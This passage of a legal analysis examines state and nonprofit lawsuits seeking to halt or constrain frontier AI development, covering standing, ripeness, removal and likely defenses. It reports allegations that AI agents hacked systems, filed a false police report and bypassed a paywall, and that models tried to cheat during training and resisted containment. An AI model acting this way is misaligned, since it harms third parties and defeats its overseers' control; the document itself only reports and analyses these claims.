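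The states' allegation that OpenAI concealed what it knew about ChatGPT would better support an order requiring the company to publish its safety tests before it releases another model. OpenAI would know how to comply, and nobody would have to define human values. The condition the states propose may be impossible to meet, and so could amount to a ban, because researchers do not agree on how to measure alignment and no developer can guarantee it.

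Suing in several courts improves the chance that some judge will grant the order. If each of the eight suits had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a flaw in the shared legal theory would weaken every suit. Still, OpenAI has to win every suit, and a single order halting a model's development could affect users in every state.

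### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The plaintiffs in San Francisco are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. The team includes a lawyer from LASST, which has its own suit over the Hugging Face attack. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the judge to stop the five developers from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. They also want to stop the developers from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

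They base the case on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence)
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
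- releasing models that their own developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that the developers violate state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that AI agents recently tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

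Under the test in *Pacific Legal Foundation*, a judge might find some of these claims ripe and others not. The hacking claim is ripe, because the judge can examine what the agents did and whether it was illegal. The claim about superintelligence concerns systems that nobody has built, and their capabilities and safeguards may differ between developers. The judge could say, as the California Supreme Court said of the beach guidelines, that the dispute is still too abstract. The claim about self-improvement is in between, since developers already use AI in their research.

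The nonprofits would argue that waiting would cause hardship. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Platkin says they want the court to act before the risks cause "devastating and irreversible harm." The beach property owners could apply for a permit and sue if they disliked its terms, but nobody could sue after human extinction. This is a good answer to the argument for waiting, but it does not give a judge anything more concrete to decide.

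As with the break-ins during testing, the incidents support a containment order better than a freeze, which would leave the models involved in use.

The nonprofits allege that the danger will grow as models become more capable. That is plausible, and OpenAI found that attempts to cheat became more common during one training run. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 had, so a judge could not assume that every more capable model will be harder to control.

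The developers would also question what "more capable" means. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the order might block a model that is safer because it is better at recognizing dangerous requests. The starting point is also unclear. If OpenAI's most capable system was unreleased when the suit was filed, as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra may have been, the wording might let the company release that system. The nonprofits could fix these problems by limiting release to models already available to the public and naming tests of cyber and biological capability.

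### Diverted resources and the federal courts

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories without claiming that he had lost anything. Under that rule, the Fresno resident could have sued the developer in the same way. In 2004, voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show that the unfair practice injured them and cost them money or property.

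The nonprofits claim this kind of loss. According to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models.

The plaintiffs will rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, threatened to drop doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent more than 200 hours helping them respond. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that this time could count as lost money or property. An organization qualifies if it spends money responding to an unfair practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had, but the cost of the lawsuit doesn't count.

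The four plaintiffs may not all meet this test. Heat Initiative works on children's online safety, so it could say that AI has taken staff away from its other campaigns. The Alliance for Secure AI will find that harder to argue because AI risk is its normal work. The nonprofits must also link their spending to each developer. The four incidents on the complaint's first page of allegations involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Meta could fairly ask which of its own models caused the plaintiffs to spend money.

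A federal court would probably reject the same claim. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the abortion-drug case, medical groups also said they had diverted money to studying the drug and campaigning against the FDA's decisions. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against what it opposes. He distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord's lies about vacant apartments had directly disrupted a housing group's counseling service. The nonprofits would have a stronger claim if they showed that AI incidents had disrupted a service they provide.

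In Proposition 64, voters declared that they meant to stop suits by people without an injury under the federal Constitution's standing rules. The developers might argue that California should therefore follow the stricter version of those rules in place since 2024. This is a serious argument for the California Supreme Court, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* for now.

The developers' obvious alternative is removal, which means moving a case from state court to federal court. A defendant can usually do this if the plaintiff relies on federal law, or if the parties are citizens of different states and enough money is at stake. Uthmeier's complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, and a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose. His September motion is before the state court in Highlands County, according to Mesazhi's *Autoritetet e Floridës i kërkojnë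 gjykatës të bllokojë ChatGPT-në e OpenAI-t*, an Albanian news report. The nonprofits also rely on state law, in their case California's, and defendants normally cannot remove a case on citizenship grounds when any defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all headquartered in California.

Even a successful removal might gain the developers little. A defendant that removes a case has to show that the federal court can hear it, so the developers would first have to defend the nonprofits' standing. If they then persuaded the judge that the nonprofits lacked standing, federal law would require the judge to remand the case, or return it to state court, a rule the Ninth Circuit applied in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016). *Hippocratic Medicine* could therefore keep the nonprofits' suit out of federal court, but could not end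 it.

### What the executives' warnings prove

Florida and the nonprofits both rely on warnings from the people who run these companies. According to Mesazhi, Uthmeier cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council in September that humanity could lose control over the future of AI. The nonprofits quote Altman, Amodei and Musk at length and cite a Google DeepMind paper listing harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

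Some of these statements are weak evidence because they are old. In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That was about ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, so the statement is hard to treat as an admission by the company. Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon dates from 2014.

Amodei's estimate is more useful because it is recent and numerical. In 2025 he put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That figure covers the whole industry and gives no probability for Anthropic's next model. Amodei has also said the risk is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they do not, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Anthropic would say it is building AI the right way.

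The warnings are better evidence that the executives knew about the danger, which can matter in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses before it poisoned more children. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies, or businesses they had taken over, knew about the hazard when they promoted the paint for indoor use. The nonprofits could use the executives' statements in the same way. But doctors already knew what lead does to children, while experts still disagree about what more capable models will do.

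The nonprofits could also use Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the company warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic will reply that companies list remote risks in such filings to avoid later suits by shareholders. That is a fair point about probability, but if no insurer could pay for the harm, Anthropic would struggle to argue that damages after a catastrophe would be an adequate remedy.

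Former employees may be more persuasive than executives because they can describe what they saw. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the nonprofits also cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who described the risk as worse than a nuclear meltdown. Any testimony he gave about a missing safeguard might settle more than his opinion alone would.

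### Defenses the developers have yet to raise

None of the five developers had answered the nonprofits by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, so the following are arguments they could make.

The developers could first argue that SB 53 permits their work. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted. The legislature wrote SB 53's rules on safety frameworks on the assumption that developers would keep building frontier models. The governor also vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned some releases, and a court order halting development would be stricter than that bill.

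The nonprofits can reply that *Cel-Tech* itself distinguished between making an activity lawful and failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not give anyone permission to train a dangerous model, and a veto does not create a right to release one. The nonprofits have the better argument on the decision's wording.

A request that the judge stay out of the dispute would be harder to answer. California judges can decline a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complex economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital was left unpaid when a doctors' group that the insurer PacifiCare used as an intermediary went bankrupt. The appeals court refused to decide whether this common way of paying for health care was unfair, because it thought the question belonged to the legislature. A judge who halted development at five AI companies would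 have to decide how capable a model may be and when it is safe enough to release, which looks even more like the legislature's job. The argument is much weaker against an order to stop agents from breaking into other people's computers, since judges routinely enforce laws against hacking.

Developers could also use Judge Otake's point in *Hunt* that other companies would carry on. OpenAI's remark about "not just one company" suggests it may make this argument in Florida, where it and its chief executive are the only defendants. The nonprofits have partly avoided the problem by suing five developers, but foreign companies would still be free to build more capable models. A freeze might still give the public more time, and its value would depend on how far behind the foreign companies were.

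Antitrust law gives the developers a reason to be careful about settling. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. Four paying AI subscribers have responded with a federal antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to CBS News. If the five developers settled with the nonprofits by promising one another a freeze, they would strengthen that case. Obeying a court order that each of them had opposed would be much safer, so even a developer that wants a slowdown has a reason to fight the nonprofits in court rather than settle.
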